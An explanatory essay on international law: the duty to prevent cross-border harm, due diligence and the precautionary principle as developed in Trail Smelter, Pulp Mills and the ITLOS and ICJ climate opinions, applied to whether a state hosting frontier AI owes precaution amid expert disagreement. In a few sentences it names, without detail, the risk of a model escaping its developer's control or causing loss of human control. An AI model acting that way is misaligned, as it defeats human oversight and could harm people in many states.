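# Precaution and due diligence in international law when experts disagree about AI risk

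## The duty to prevent cross-border harm, and what precaution adds

International law requires every state to take care that activities on its territory do not cause significant harm to other states. Lawyers call this the duty to prevent, or the no-harm rule. The required standard of care is called due diligence, which means a state must make reasonable best efforts but need not guarantee success. A related rule, the precautionary approach, concerns what a state should do while the science is unsettled. Both developed largely through disputes over pollution, and no international court has yet ruled on how either applies to artificial intelligence.

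Suppose a company trains frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, in one country (the host state). Some specialists warn that such models could cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control, and that the damage would cross borders. Other, equally qualified specialists call the warning baseless. A neighbouring state, which has no frontier developer of its own and no say over the one next door, asks what the host owes it. The host can reply that nothing has happened yet, and that experts disagree about whether anything will. The duty to prevent harm largely answers the first point. The second is harder to answer, and it is the reason precaution matters.

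### From a smelter to a general rule

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, traced the history of the duty to prevent cross-border harm in its opinion on climate change (the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025)). An advisory opinion answers a legal question from a body authorized to ask it, here the UN General Assembly. It does not bind states, but it carries authority. The court's account begins with a smelter at Trail, British Columbia.

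A private company ran the smelter at Trail, in Canada, and its sulphur dioxide drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State. In 1930 the smelter put about 10,000 tons of sulphur a month into the air. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration, and the tribunal gave its final award in the *Trail Smelter Arbitration* in 1941. The tribunal knew of no earlier international decision on air pollution, so it relied on US Supreme Court cases about disputes involving American states. From these it drew the rule that a state may not "use or permit the use of its territory" so that fumes injure the land or people of another, if the case is serious and the evidence of injury is strong. The word "permit" matters for AI because the tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct even though the government did not run it. The tribunal also imposed lasting emission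 controls on the plant, but only after a trial period from 1938 to 1940, because it and its scientific advisers thought the earlier data inadequate.

The same award shows how the rules of proof can defeat a claim. The burden of proof decides which side loses on a point if the evidence does not settle it, and the standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before a court accepts a fact. In the Trail case, the United States bore the burden and had to meet a high standard, "clear and convincing evidence". It had already recovered $78,000 for damage between January 1932 and October 1937. Its claim for the next three years failed because it could not prove that any particular drift of fumes had injured crops or trees.

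The tribunal took that standard from a suit in which New York tried to block New Jersey plans that it feared would pollute New York Bay. Some experts predicted foul smells and unsightly deposits, while others, whom the tribunal described as "equally reliable", were confident that the water would be clean enough. New York lost because the experts were split. A host state would surely cite this case, since the founding award of the duty to prevent took its standard of proof from it. But the case supports a host state less than it seems to, because New York was asking a court to restrain another state by injunction. What a government must do of its own accord, before anyone sues it, is a separate question, and later decisions cover it in much more detail than *Trail Smelter* does.

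In 1949, the International Court of Justice stated the rule more broadly, without limiting it to fumes, in *Corfu Channel*, a case between the United Kingdom and Albania: every state has an obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of other states. This added a knowledge requirement, so a state is not responsible for everything that happens inside its borders. Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, a chapter on due diligence and AI, read the obligation as covering what a state knows or should know. This reading matters because otherwise a government could avoid responsibility by not looking.

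In *Pulp Mills*, Argentina sued Uruguay over its authorisation of two pulp mills on a river the two states share. The International Court of Justice (2010) described prevention as a customary rule that originates in the due diligence a state owes in its own territory. Customary law binds states without a treaty; it arises when states follow a general practice, believing that the law requires it. Under this rule, a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities in its territory, or anywhere under its jurisdiction, that cause significant damage to another state's environment.

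In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations but not its substantive ones, according to the press release on the judgment. Uruguay had issued the first environmental authorisations, in October 2003 and February 2005, without first informing the joint river commission. Those procedural obligations came from a 1975 treaty on the river, so they do not bind other states. But the court also held that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment wherever a proposed industrial activity risks significant adverse effects across a border, particularly on a shared resource. Unlike an advisory opinion, the judgment was binding on both parties.

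Both the scope of the duty and the age of due diligence bear on AI. In the climate proceedings, the court concluded that the duty extends to global environmental problems, rejecting some states' argument that it covers only direct harm from one country to another, such as smoke crossing a border. The court relied on its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which had extended the duty to areas beyond any state's control. Due diligence is older than environmental law, as the International Law Association (2014) recounts in a study group's first report. Governments had to take reasonable steps to protect foreigners on their soil, and Justice Moore, in the *Lotus* case, thought it well settled that a state must use due diligence to prevent people in its territory from committing crimes against other nations. He was drawing on an 1887 American decision about counterfeit foreign currency.

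### Conduct, not result

A host state that did everything it reasonably could to prevent harm has not breached the duty to prevent, even if harm occurs. The International Court of Justice explained this in its 2007 judgment on the Genocide Convention and repeated it in the climate opinion. A state cannot be obliged to succeed whatever the circumstances; its obligation is "to employ all means reasonably available" so as to prevent the harm as far as possible. McIntyre's *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle* likewise emphasises that a breach depends on how the state of origin behaved, and that harm alone does not decide the case.

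The duty to prevent cross-border harm is compatible with some remaining risk, as a Swiss dispute recounted in the *Trail Smelter Arbitration* illustrates. The canton of Soleure complained that a shooting range in neighbouring Argovia endangered its territory, and the Swiss Federal Court ordered the shooting to stop. Argovia then planned improvements to the range, but Soleure wanted all danger removed. The court thought this demand went too far, since only mountain valleys offer perfectly safe ranges, and it let the shooting resume once Argovia had finished the works. The disagreement is over how much risk may remain and what a state must first do to reduce it.

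In the United Nations text of the 2025 opinion, the effort starts with a national system of legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, and enough vigilance to make that system work. The effort must cover both private and public operators. How much a given state must do (the standard of care) depends on several factors. *Due Diligence in International Law* (Besson, 2023) lists among them the state's knowledge of the risk, its capacity to act, its control over the source, and the degree and severity of the danger. The court said that the standard rises with the probability and seriousness of the possible harm, and that the assessment is objective, so a government's sincere belief that it has done enough is not decisive. These factors do not give states a fixed list of steps to follow, and McIntyre concedes that the standard can be uncertain in practice.

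The host's first reply, that nothing has happened yet, fails because the court held in 2025 that the duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has yet occurred. However, the handbook chapter *Harm Prevention* points out that it is unclear whether a lack of diligence is a breach on its own if no harm follows. The host may therefore owe diligence now, but the neighbour may not be able to hold it responsible for a lapse before harm occurs.

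### Principle 15 and its conditions

The best-known statement of precaution is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, which is not a treaty. Under Principle 15, states should apply the precautionary approach widely, as far as their capabilities allow. If there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment, a government may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" to put off cost-effective steps against it. The principle contains four conditions, each open to dispute.

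Principle 15 applies only when the threatened damage is serious or irreversible. This appears to be a stricter test than the one for the duty to prevent, which covers "significant" harm, so a risk might trigger the duty without meeting Principle 15's threshold. Catastrophic AI risk, if it is real, would easily meet both.

Experts dispute whether the threat is real, and the condition about certainty addresses that kind of doubt. Under it, a government may not postpone a measure because the science is incomplete, though it may do so for other reasons, such as that the measure would not work. The wording does not distinguish between reasons for the lack of certainty, so it covers both a young field with hardly any data and a mature field with plenty of data whose experts are split into two opposing camps. Courts might treat the two differently, and that difference could decide a case about AI.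 The principle also sets no minimum amount of evidence for a worry to count as a "threat". A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea supplied one in 2011 with the phrase "plausible indications".

Principle 15's requirement that measures be cost-effective makes the uncertainty relevant again. To judge whether a measure is cost-effective, a government needs some estimate of how likely the harm is and how far the measure would reduce it, and experts disagree about both. A measure that imposes a small burden, such as requiring developers to report serious incidents, can be justified even on quite low estimates of the danger, whereas a halt to training can be justified only to someone who already gives the warnings substantial weight. A state can therefore accept Principle 15 in full and still resist the more burdensome measures by disputing the probabilities.

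By contrast, capabilities raise the standard of care for most states that could plausibly host frontier AI. The climate opinion quotes the International Law Commission, the UN body that works to codify international law, for the view that more care is due from a state with a well-developed economy and "highly evolved systems and structures of governance". Limited means can excuse a good deal, but the court refused to let them justify undue delay or a general exemption. A country with the money and power supply for frontier AI would have trouble arguing that it was too poor to take care. It might have a better case, at least for a while, if it argued that it had too few officials who understand the models.

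### Known risks and uncertain ones

Prevention, in the narrow sense, applies to risks that people understand, while precaution applies to risks whose existence or size is in doubt. At Trail the mechanism was familiar, since sulphur dioxide in sufficient concentration injures plants, and the parties disputed the location, timing and severity of the damage. The court's 2025 wording follows this division. States "are required to" take appropriate measures where reliable scientific evidence of a risk exists, and under scientific uncertainty they "should also not refrain from or delay" preventive action, which is weaker language. But the court also agreed with the 2011 chamber that precaution is part of due diligence, which makes it harder to treat precaution as only advice.

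The distinction between prevention and precaution is blurred. *Harm Prevention* lists it among the field's open questions because both concern risk and neither requires damage to have occurred. The distinction still matters in practice to the neighbour of an AI host. If the catastrophic risk counts as established, the neighbour can rely on ordinary prevention, and the host must meet a demanding standard. If it does not, the neighbour has to rely on precaution. A host state that proves the experts disagree therefore moves the dispute from prevention to precaution, but it still has to explain why it did not act.

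A neighbouring state bringing a claim over AI would also have to show two things that do not depend on how certain the risk is. The first is that the duty covers the kind of harm it suffered, since the leading modern cases concern the environment. The second is that the harm was caused from the host state, which is harder to establish for software that people can copy and run in many countries than for fumes from a smelter.

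## The tribunal's holding that precaution is part of due diligence

The leading judicial statement on precaution arose from a question about liability for deep-seabed exploration. In 2008 Nauru, a small Pacific island state, sponsored a company that wanted to explore the seabed for polymetallic nodules, which are lumps of metal-rich rock. The nodules lie in "the Area", the legal name for the seabed beyond any state's jurisdiction. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the Area is the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority manages its minerals. By 2010 Nauru was worried about money and wanted to know what a sponsoring state would owe if its company caused damage.

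The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) summarised Nauru's reasoning in *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011). Nauru lacked the money and technology to mine the ocean floor itself, so it had to work through private firms, and it had assumed that it could keep its liabilities low. A state that sponsors seabed mining could lose "more than it actually has", whereas a state that mines on land generally risks only what it already has, such as its own environment.

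In March 2010 Nauru proposed that the Authority seek an advisory opinion on specific questions about sponsors' liability. The Authority's Council instead asked three more abstract questions: what obligations sponsoring states have, how far they are liable when a company breaks the rules, and what measures they must take. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, a group of eleven ITLOS judges, answered unanimously on 1 February 2011 in its first decision. Because the questions were general, the judges could explain due diligence in general terms too.

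### From mining regulations to a general duty

The Chamber distinguished a sponsor's duty to use due diligence to make its company follow the rules from its "direct obligations", which it must meet itself whatever the company does. The Chamber listed precaution among the direct obligations because of two sets of regulations, one for nodules and one for polymetallic sulphides, another type of deposit. Under both, sponsoring states "shall apply a precautionary approach", as reflected in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. Principle 15 is not binding by itself, but the Chamber held in paragraph 127 that the regulations had turned it into a binding obligation.

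That part of the reasoning is hard to dispute, but its scope is narrow. The Chamber noted that the obligation is still subject to the limits in Principle 15, such as the requirements that the threatened damage be serious or irreversible and that the measures be cost-effective. It added that the regulations covered only prospecting and exploration for two types of mineral. A state that sponsors no seabed mining has no obligations under them.

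In paragraph 131 the Chamber went further and held that precaution is "an integral part" of the general duty of diligence, even outside the regulations. That duty requires a sponsor to take all appropriate measures to prevent damage that "might result" from its contractor's work. The Chamber held that the duty still applies when the scientific evidence about an activity's scope and possible harm is insufficient, as long as there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A sponsor that disregards those risks, it said, fails in its due diligence and also breaches the precautionary approach.

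This step fits the Chamber's earlier description of due diligence, in paragraph 117, as a "variable concept". Measures that are good enough today can become inadequate in light of new scientific or technological knowledge. Riskier activities also call for more care, so commercial mining may demand more than exploration, and exploration more than prospecting. If a state could ignore every warning until the evidence was complete, it would often adjust too late and would have a reason not to look for evidence.

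The only conduct the Chamber ruled out was disregarding the risk. It did not hold that a sponsor must halt an activity until someone proves it safe, and in paragraph 131 it named no particular measure. A sponsor could argue that it had not disregarded the risk if it investigated a plausible warning and gave reasons for a modest response, but not if it never investigated.

Paragraph 131 is also narrower than later quotations from it suggest. The Chamber wrote only about sponsoring states and damage from their contractors. When it said that the duty applied outside the regulations, it may have meant throughout international law, or only in seabed mining that the regulations did not yet cover, such as the commercial extraction it had mentioned one paragraph earlier. On the narrower reading, the 2011 opinion alone would give the neighbour of an AI host very little to rely on.

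The Chamber cited limited authority for treating precaution as part of due diligence. In paragraph 132 it relied on ITLOS's 1999 order in the *Southern Bluefin Tuna* cases, a fishing dispute in which Australia and New Zealand opposed Japan. ITLOS had told the parties to act with "prudence and caution", and had found urgent measures necessary although it could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence. The Chamber thought a link between diligence and precaution was "implicit" in this order, but none of the passages it quoted mentions either idea by name. The order offers some support, because the judges asked for action before the science was settled, but it does not explain why diligence requires such action.

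The Chamber stopped short of calling the precautionary approach customary law. In paragraph 135 it observed that a growing number of treaties and other instruments include the approach, many of them in the words of Principle 15. In its view, this had "initiated a trend" towards making the approach customary. It found further support in the mining regulations and in a remark in the 2010 *Pulp Mills* judgment that precaution "may be relevant" to interpreting the river treaty in that case. Ten paragraphs later the Chamber stated without qualification that environmental impact assessment is a general obligation under customary law, so the judges were evidently willing to call a rule customary when they thought it was.

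### The full tribunal in 2024

The whole tribunal returned to the subject in an opinion on climate change requested by a commission of small island states. ITLOS (2024) interpreted article 194 of the Convention, which requires states to take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control pollution of the sea. It held in paragraph 213 that states do not need scientific certainty to decide which measures are necessary. Where certainty is lacking, they "must apply the precautionary approach". The tribunal found this approach implicit in the Convention's definition of pollution, which includes potential harmful effects, although the Convention never mentions precaution.

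In paragraph 242 the tribunal repeated the 2011 holding with two changes. A state now falls short if it disregarded the risks of activities under its jurisdiction or control or "did not adequately account for" them. The added words make the test stricter, since a government that acknowledges a warning but does too little can fail it. The tribunal also left out the phrase "plausible indications" and said only that the duty holds even if the evidence about the probability and severity of harm is insufficient.

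Without that phrase, the 2024 test states no minimum, but the judges probably did not mean that any suspicion of harm is enough. They had just found, on the best available science, that greenhouse gas emissions pose a high risk of foreseeable and severe harm to the sea, so they did not need to say how little evidence would be enough. The opinion also tests precaution only weakly, because the tribunal justified its "stringent" standard of diligence by the established science.

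The 2024 opinion widened the group of states covered, from sponsors of mining companies to every party to the Convention. The tribunal quoted the 2011 remark about a trend towards customary law, but did not say whether the trend had produced a customary rule. In paragraph 223 it held that a state which fails to take all necessary measures bears international responsibility. But EJIL: Talk!'s *"Stringent Due Diligence", Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States* points out that the tribunal confined itself to what states must do and did not work out the legal consequences of a breach.

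### The International Court of Justice in 2025

ITLOS deals with the law of the sea, while the International Court of Justice can rule on any part of international law, so the Court's agreement with the tribunal carries more weight outside the law of the sea. The Court addressed precaution under the customary duty to prevent harm in paragraphs 293 and 294 of its climate opinion.

In paragraph 294 the Court said that it "agrees with the conclusion reached by ITLOS" and quoted the core of the 2011 passage. It changed the Chamber's "a sponsoring State" to "a State" and placed the whole statement under the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment. This matters for AI because several leading developers are based in the United States, which is bound by the customary duty but has not joined the treaty that the 2011 and 2024 opinions interpret. The new wording also removes most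 of the doubt about whether the 2011 Chamber was speaking only of mining.

In 2011 the Chamber applied the duty where evidence was insufficient "but where there are plausible indications of potential risks". The Court quoted only the words after "but", and in paragraph 293 it replaced the reference to insufficient evidence with "in the face of scientific uncertainty". Uncertainty is the wider term, since it also covers questions on which experts read ample evidence differently. The Court gave no sign that it intended to widen the test, and on climate change it had no need to. But a neighbour of an AI host would rely on the 2025 wording because it covers that kind of disagreement.

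Read alone, paragraph 293 would support a host state that claimed it must act on proven risks but is only encouraged to act on uncertain ones. The state would point out that the Court used "required" for reliable evidence and the weaker "should" for uncertainty. The two words appear in consecutive sentences, so the difference is hard to dismiss as loose drafting.

Paragraph 294 makes that position difficult to defend. The Court accepted there that a state "would not meet its obligation of due diligence" if it disregarded plausible indications, and failing to meet an obligation is a breach. The two paragraphs are consistent if they answer separate questions. A state has a binding duty not to ignore a plausible risk. Once it has taken the risk seriously, it has some freedom in choosing measures, and the Court guides that choice without setting a fixed requirement. The Court did not spell this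 out, but reading the whole passage as advice would deprive its agreement with the 2011 Chamber of any effect.

In the last sentence of paragraph 294, the Court added another qualification, that the precautionary approach or principle guides states "where applicable" in determining the standard of conduct that the duty to prevent requires. The Court did not explain when precaution applies. A host state might argue that it applies only where a treaty provides for it, as the climate treaties do. That is hard to reconcile with paragraph 161, where the Court described precaution as applicable in interpreting the most directly relevant rules, including customary ones. More plausibly, "where applicable" refers to the conditions in Principle 15, such as a threat of serious or irreversible damage. It could also mean that precaution matters only when the evidence is uncertain, since ordinary prevention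 covers other cases. Paragraph 136 supports this last reading, because the Court referred there to "appropriate and, if necessary, precautionary measures".

### How much authority the holding has

Nauru had asked about liability for mining, and the regulations already settled whether sponsors must take precautions. A sceptic can therefore argue that paragraph 131 was an unnecessary general remark by judges whose task was to interpret a specialised regime. Lawyers usually give less weight to remarks that were not needed to reach a decision.

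The Chamber treated the point as more than a remark by repeating it in its formal reply to the Council, which ITLOS printed in its press release, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011). According to that reply, the obligation to apply a precautionary approach is an integral part of the sponsor's due diligence and is "applicable beyond the scope of the two Regulations". All eleven judges agreed to the reply.

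The standard contract for exploring sulphides required the company to apply a precautionary approach, but the standard contract for nodules did not. In paragraph 134 the Chamber held that a sponsor must nevertheless use its own legal system to require a nodule company to adopt the approach, and it based this only on the general obligation in paragraph 131. Nauru's company was seeking nodules, so the supposedly unnecessary paragraph 131 directly affected Nauru, which had raised the matter.

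The sceptic can still say that paragraph 131 had little authority behind it in 2011, and its reliance on the tuna order supports this objection. Two later opinions have strengthened it, one by the full tribunal and one by the International Court of Justice. UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025, Obligations of States* notes that the 2025 opinion was only the fifth of the Court's 29 to be adopted unanimously. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) describes the Court as unanimous on every aspect of the operative part, which contains the formal answers. However, paragraphs 293 and 294 belong to the reasoning, and the judges attached twelve separate opinions, so the unanimous vote does not establish that every judge agreed with those paragraphs.

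The holding has been repeated, but none of the three opinions applied it to a particular state's conduct, because advisory proceedings do not normally do that. The science was also strong in both climate opinions, and in paragraph 137 the International Court of Justice called the risk to the climate "indisputably established". The judges in those proceedings therefore endorsed a rule for uncertain risks when the central risk was not in doubt. Such a rule is easier to endorse when nobody has to pay for a precaution that may prove unnecessary, and a court facing a real dispute over AI might read it more narrowly.

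All three opinions are advisory, so a host state that ignored them would not breach a judgment. But they set out what the judges think existing law requires, and if the judges are right, that law binds states anyway. The Court relies on earlier opinions in this way, as it did in 2025 with its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. A government that wanted to reject the 2011 holding would have to show that the judges had misread the law, not just that nobody had ordered it to comply.

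### Whether precaution is customary law

States have disagreed about the status of precaution for decades. In 1998 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization heard a dispute about beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The European Communities argued that the precautionary principle was already customary law. The United States denied this and called it an "approach", while Canada thought a rule might be emerging. The Appellate Body declined to decide. The choice between "approach" and "principle" still reflects the dispute. ITLOS uses "approach", although its Chamber noted that the French text of the sulphides contract says "principle". The International Court of Justice wrote "approach or principle" and took no side.

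In 2025 the Court had an obvious opportunity to settle the matter but did not take it. It reported in paragraph 158 that many participants had addressed whether states are required to exercise precaution on climate change, but it did not say what they had argued. It had described two opposing positions on the scope of the duty to prevent and chosen between them. For precaution, it quoted Principle 15 and noted that the climate treaties also call for precautionary measures.

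The Court listed precaution among the "guiding principles" of the applicable law, with equity and sustainable development, but did not declare it to be customary law. It did count the duty to prevent significant harm and the duty to co-operate as customary law, and it cited state practice for the duty to co-operate. It left the "polluter pays" principle out of the applicable law because the climate treaties do not contain it and states have not accepted that it applies directly between them. Precaution therefore ranks above "polluter pays" but below a standalone duty that a state can breach.

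The 2011 holding does not, however, depend on precaution being a customary rule. One argument for requiring precaution is that states generally take precautions and believe the law requires them to, which would make precaution a customary rule in its own right. The other is that the duty of diligence is already customary, and a state that ignores plausible signs of serious harm is not being diligent. The courts have relied on the second argument. A government can therefore consistently deny that precaution is custom and still be bound by the 2011 holding. To reject the holding, it would have to deny that diligence includes attention to incomplete evidence.

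The seabed regime illustrates why the choice between these arguments matters. A sponsoring state is not liable for damage its company causes if it has taken all necessary and appropriate measures to make the company comply. According to the Chamber's formal reply, this defence does not cover a sponsor's failure to meet its direct obligations. Precaution is a direct obligation under the mining regulations, so a sponsor that neglects it cannot use its good supervision of the company as a defence. Outside those regulations, where precaution is only part of due diligence, a court would weigh it together with everything else the state did and had the means to do.

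Critics can object that the courts have used due diligence to introduce a precautionary rule that some states refused to accept directly. The objection has some force, because the Chamber offered little evidence of state practice. But the rule introduced this way is modest. It does not ban anything or shift the burden of proof to the developer of a risky technology. To reject it, a state would have to argue that a careful government may ignore plausible signs of serious harm until the proof is complete, which few governments would say about a neighbour's nuclear plant.

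### Guidance or obligation

Not all the judges of the International Court of Justice were satisfied with how it handled precaution. Lalonde (2026), in *Implications of the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on State Obligations around Climate Change*, quotes Judge Charlesworth's complaint that the opinion "does not explain how the precautionary principle applies" to climate change or how it fits with states' other obligations. In Charlesworth's account, prevention concerns risk, precaution concerns uncertainty, and the two "operate on a continuum". She thought ITLOS had offered a better model in 2024 because it explained how precaution affects the duty to carry out environmental impact assessments.

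The opinion's text supports her on this point. The Court discussed risk assessment in paragraph 295, immediately after precaution, but did not connect the two. It did not say whether plausible indications are enough to require an assessment, or whether the assessment must cover risks that only some experts take seriously. These may be the most practical questions for a new technology, because governments often find out whether a worry has any basis by doing an assessment.

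Lalonde, who led research for a campaign body that put evidence before the Court, also fears that states will use the gap. They could claim that they owe only a "looser" duty of precaution towards potential harms, when the evidence supports the stricter duty to prevent highly probable ones. That argument should fail on climate change, because the Court firmly accepted the science. It is more likely to succeed on AI, where a host state can point to real disagreement about whether the catastrophic risk exists.

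Foster, in *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, reads the same opinion much more favourably. She finds that the Court embraced precaution "with thoroughness and care", and she calls it unequivocal that the principle applies under scientific uncertainty. Among other evidence, she points to the Court's wide use of the idea, in discussing both treaties and custom. She is right that the Court did not treat precaution as optional. But the sentence she quotes to show that the Court was unequivocal is the one with "should", and the Court followed it with "where applicable" and "guides". Charlesworth's criticism fits the wording better. The Court made clear that precaution counts, but said little about what a state must do to satisfy it.

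The International Law Commission could supply some of the missing detail. The 2011 Chamber took part of its account of diligence from the Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm, which require a state to make its best possible efforts to minimise a risk it cannot remove. The Commission's 2024 report contains a paper by Penelope Ridings on due diligence in international law, cited in *Resilience of UNCLOS in the Context of the Ocean-Climate Nexus* (2025).

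The African Court may address precaution sooner. IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026) records that a further request for an advisory opinion on climate change was pending before that court in August 2026. The court could explain what precaution requires in practice, but the risk would again be one that science has already established.

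## Whether the holding applies to AI

The three opinions that make precaution part of due diligence all concern the environment. Most of the AI catastrophes that specialists describe are not environmental in the ordinary sense. A model could help someone attack a power grid, or escape its developer's control, without polluting anything. Lawyers who want to apply precaution to such risks can extend the holding by analogy to other kinds of cross-border harm, or base their argument on the human right to life.

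### The analogy from environmental harm

The analogy needs three premises:

1. The duty to prevent covers serious harm that AI causes in other states.
2. A state meets that duty by using due diligence.
3. Due diligence includes precaution, whatever the kind of harm.

If all three are true, a host state may not disregard plausible indications of catastrophic AI risk.

Coco and Dias give good reasons for the first premise. Rules of international law that mention no particular technology apply to new tools as they appear, and in 2019 the parties to a UN treaty on conventional weapons agreed that international law governs lethal autonomous weapons. For cross-border harm, they rely on *Corfu Channel* and on the *Island of Palmas* award (1928), which held that a sovereign state must protect, within its territory, the rights of other states, in particular their "integrity and inviolability". Neither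 decision was about the environment. Coco and Dias's examples of harmful acts include using social media algorithms to spread falsehoods about foreign elections. Mass death in a neighbouring country would be a much clearer injury to that state's rights.

*Corfu Channel* is difficult to use here because it concerns what a state knows or should know, while precaution is for cases where nobody knows enough. The neighbour therefore has to take the wide scope of the duty from one line of cases and precaution from another. The words "should know" help connect the two, because they also cover a government that chose not to look.

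Causation is a further difficulty, particularly when several companies contribute to one product. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the firm's liability is relatively clear, but the American developer's is unsettled. Tran is discussing compensation, not the duties of states, but a host state could exploit the same uncertainty.

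The second premise is easy to accept. Coco and Dias describe due diligence as a flexible standard found in many separate duties, including the duties to prevent genocide and marine pollution. They call the result a "patchwork". This creates a problem for the third premise, because separate duties can have different thresholds. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of a particular person. That is a duty to take reasonable care, but a plausible indication of danger would not be enough to trigger it.

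The third premise is therefore the most open to attack. The host state will point out that the International Court of Justice tied the 2011 holding to significant harm to the environment when it adopted it. The state can add that the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body said in the 1998 beef dispute that precaution "still awaits authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law.

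The neighbour's best reply is that the reason for the holding doesn't depend on pollution. A government that ignores credible warnings about a weak dam is careless whether the reservoir holds cyanide or clean water. Precaution also makes most sense where damage is irreversible and proof may come too late, and an AI catastrophe would fit that description at least as well as most pollution does. But judges in environmental cases could rely on decades of treaties in which states had accepted precaution, and a court hearing an AI case would have much less support. The court could reasonably extend the holding, but no earlier decision obliges it to.

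For some AI risks, the neighbour may not need to argue by analogy to environmental harm. In its 1997 *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* judgment, the International Court of Justice held that the environment is the space in which people live and on which the health of present and future generations depends. The European Court of Human Rights later quoted this passage in a judgment reproduced in the French-language law review *Revue générale du droit*. Under the International Court's definition, an engineered pathogen or a chemical release from a sabotaged factory could count as environmental harm, but an attack on the banking system would not.

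### The right-to-life argument

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. All three are law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law and is not confined to the environment.
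2. Human extinction caused by AI is the kind of threat it covers.
3. The principle obliges states to act and does not merely permit them to.
4. The right to life requires states to protect people from grave threats, including uncertain ones and those that private companies create.
5. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

They support the claim that precaution is general by citing treaties on chemicals and biotechnology, the world trade rules on food safety, and a European Union ruling that extends precaution to health and consumer protection. They also argue that precaution was always about people. The 1972 Stockholm Declaration, an early statement of environmental principles, described both the natural and the "man-made" environment as essential to human rights, including the right to life.

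These examples show that states accept precaution outside pollution control. But the treaties cover particular products, and a host state could answer that governments write precaution into a treaty when they want it, and that they have not done so for frontier AI. The European ruling applies only within EU law. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite a 2006 trade panel that knew of no authoritative international decision recognising precaution as a general or customary principle, and the International Court of Justice did not settle that question in 2025.

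Extinction is plainly serious and irreversible, so the second step depends mostly on whether the threat is real enough. Critics also object to the cost of regulation. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain and its existential risks are not, so regulation of those risks should wait until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that Principle 15 requires only cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, and not proof that the benefits exceed the costs. They also cite Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, who accepts a version of it for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. This is a good answer to someone who would do nothing, but it does not help a government decide what level of safety to aim for.

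The 2011 seabed opinion is the main support for the third step. Druzin and colleagues add the *MOX Plant* order of 2001, in which the law of the sea tribunal held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a disputed plant. They infer from this a duty to cooperate on AI. They also think it logical to require developers to prove their products safe before selling them, but concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice declined to infer such a reversal from a precautionary approach.

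The fourth step supplies a binding obligation. The right to life appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and in regional treaties, and Druzin and colleagues regard it as customary law too. It forbids governments to kill arbitrarily and requires them to protect life. The duty to protect matters most for AI because human rights law does not yet bind companies directly.

In General Comment 36, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, interpreted the protective duty to cover "reasonably foreseeable threats" even if nobody dies. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* it considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The threat need not come from a human being, since the duty extends to disease and natural disasters, so it would be odd to exclude threats from an AI model that its developer could no longer control.

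Druzin and colleagues draw on cases about dangerous activities to describe what states must do. A government must keep assessing an activity's risks and have laws on its licensing, operation, security and supervision. It must also investigate and prosecute when people are responsible for deaths. Druzin and colleagues leave open what form AI regulation should take.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the right to life includes precaution for every kind of threat. The Human Rights Committee endorsed the precautionary approach by name, but it was discussing environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights did the same in a 2017 advisory opinion, also about environmental damage. The right-to-life argument was meant to avoid the environmental limit on precaution, but these sources have the same limit. Druzin and colleagues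 respond with the principle that courts should interpret rights so that they are effective in practice. Yuval Shany, General Comment 36's lead author, compared intervening at the last minute to "closing the stable door after the horse has bolted". That is a sensible reason for a court to extend precaution to AI, but it does not show that any court has done so.

One practical advantage of the right-to-life argument is that human rights courts and committees already hear complaints, whereas someone relying on the customary duty to prevent might struggle to find a tribunal with jurisdiction. But this advantage is smaller for the two countries that matter most for frontier AI. The United States is a party to the Covenant but has not accepted individual complaints under it, and China has signed but not ratified it.

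### How the argument treats the lack of consensus

Druzin and colleagues admit that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI threatens humanity's existence. They distinguish risks that scientists agree exist, possible risks whose likelihood is unclear, and threats whose existence scientists dispute. They put AI in the third category, but they also write that it is "generally agreed that the risk is non-zero", which would put it in the second.

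If nearly everyone accepts that AI poses some risk and the dispute is about its size, the 2011 holding fits fairly well. If qualified specialists deny that there is any threat, the neighbour must show that precaution covers that dispute too. Druzin and colleagues say that it does, because under Principle 15 lack of full certainty is no excuse for delay. But the principle applies only where there is a "threat", and the specialists disagree about whether there is one. A "non-zero" risk is not a usable threshold either, since almost every human activity would meet it.

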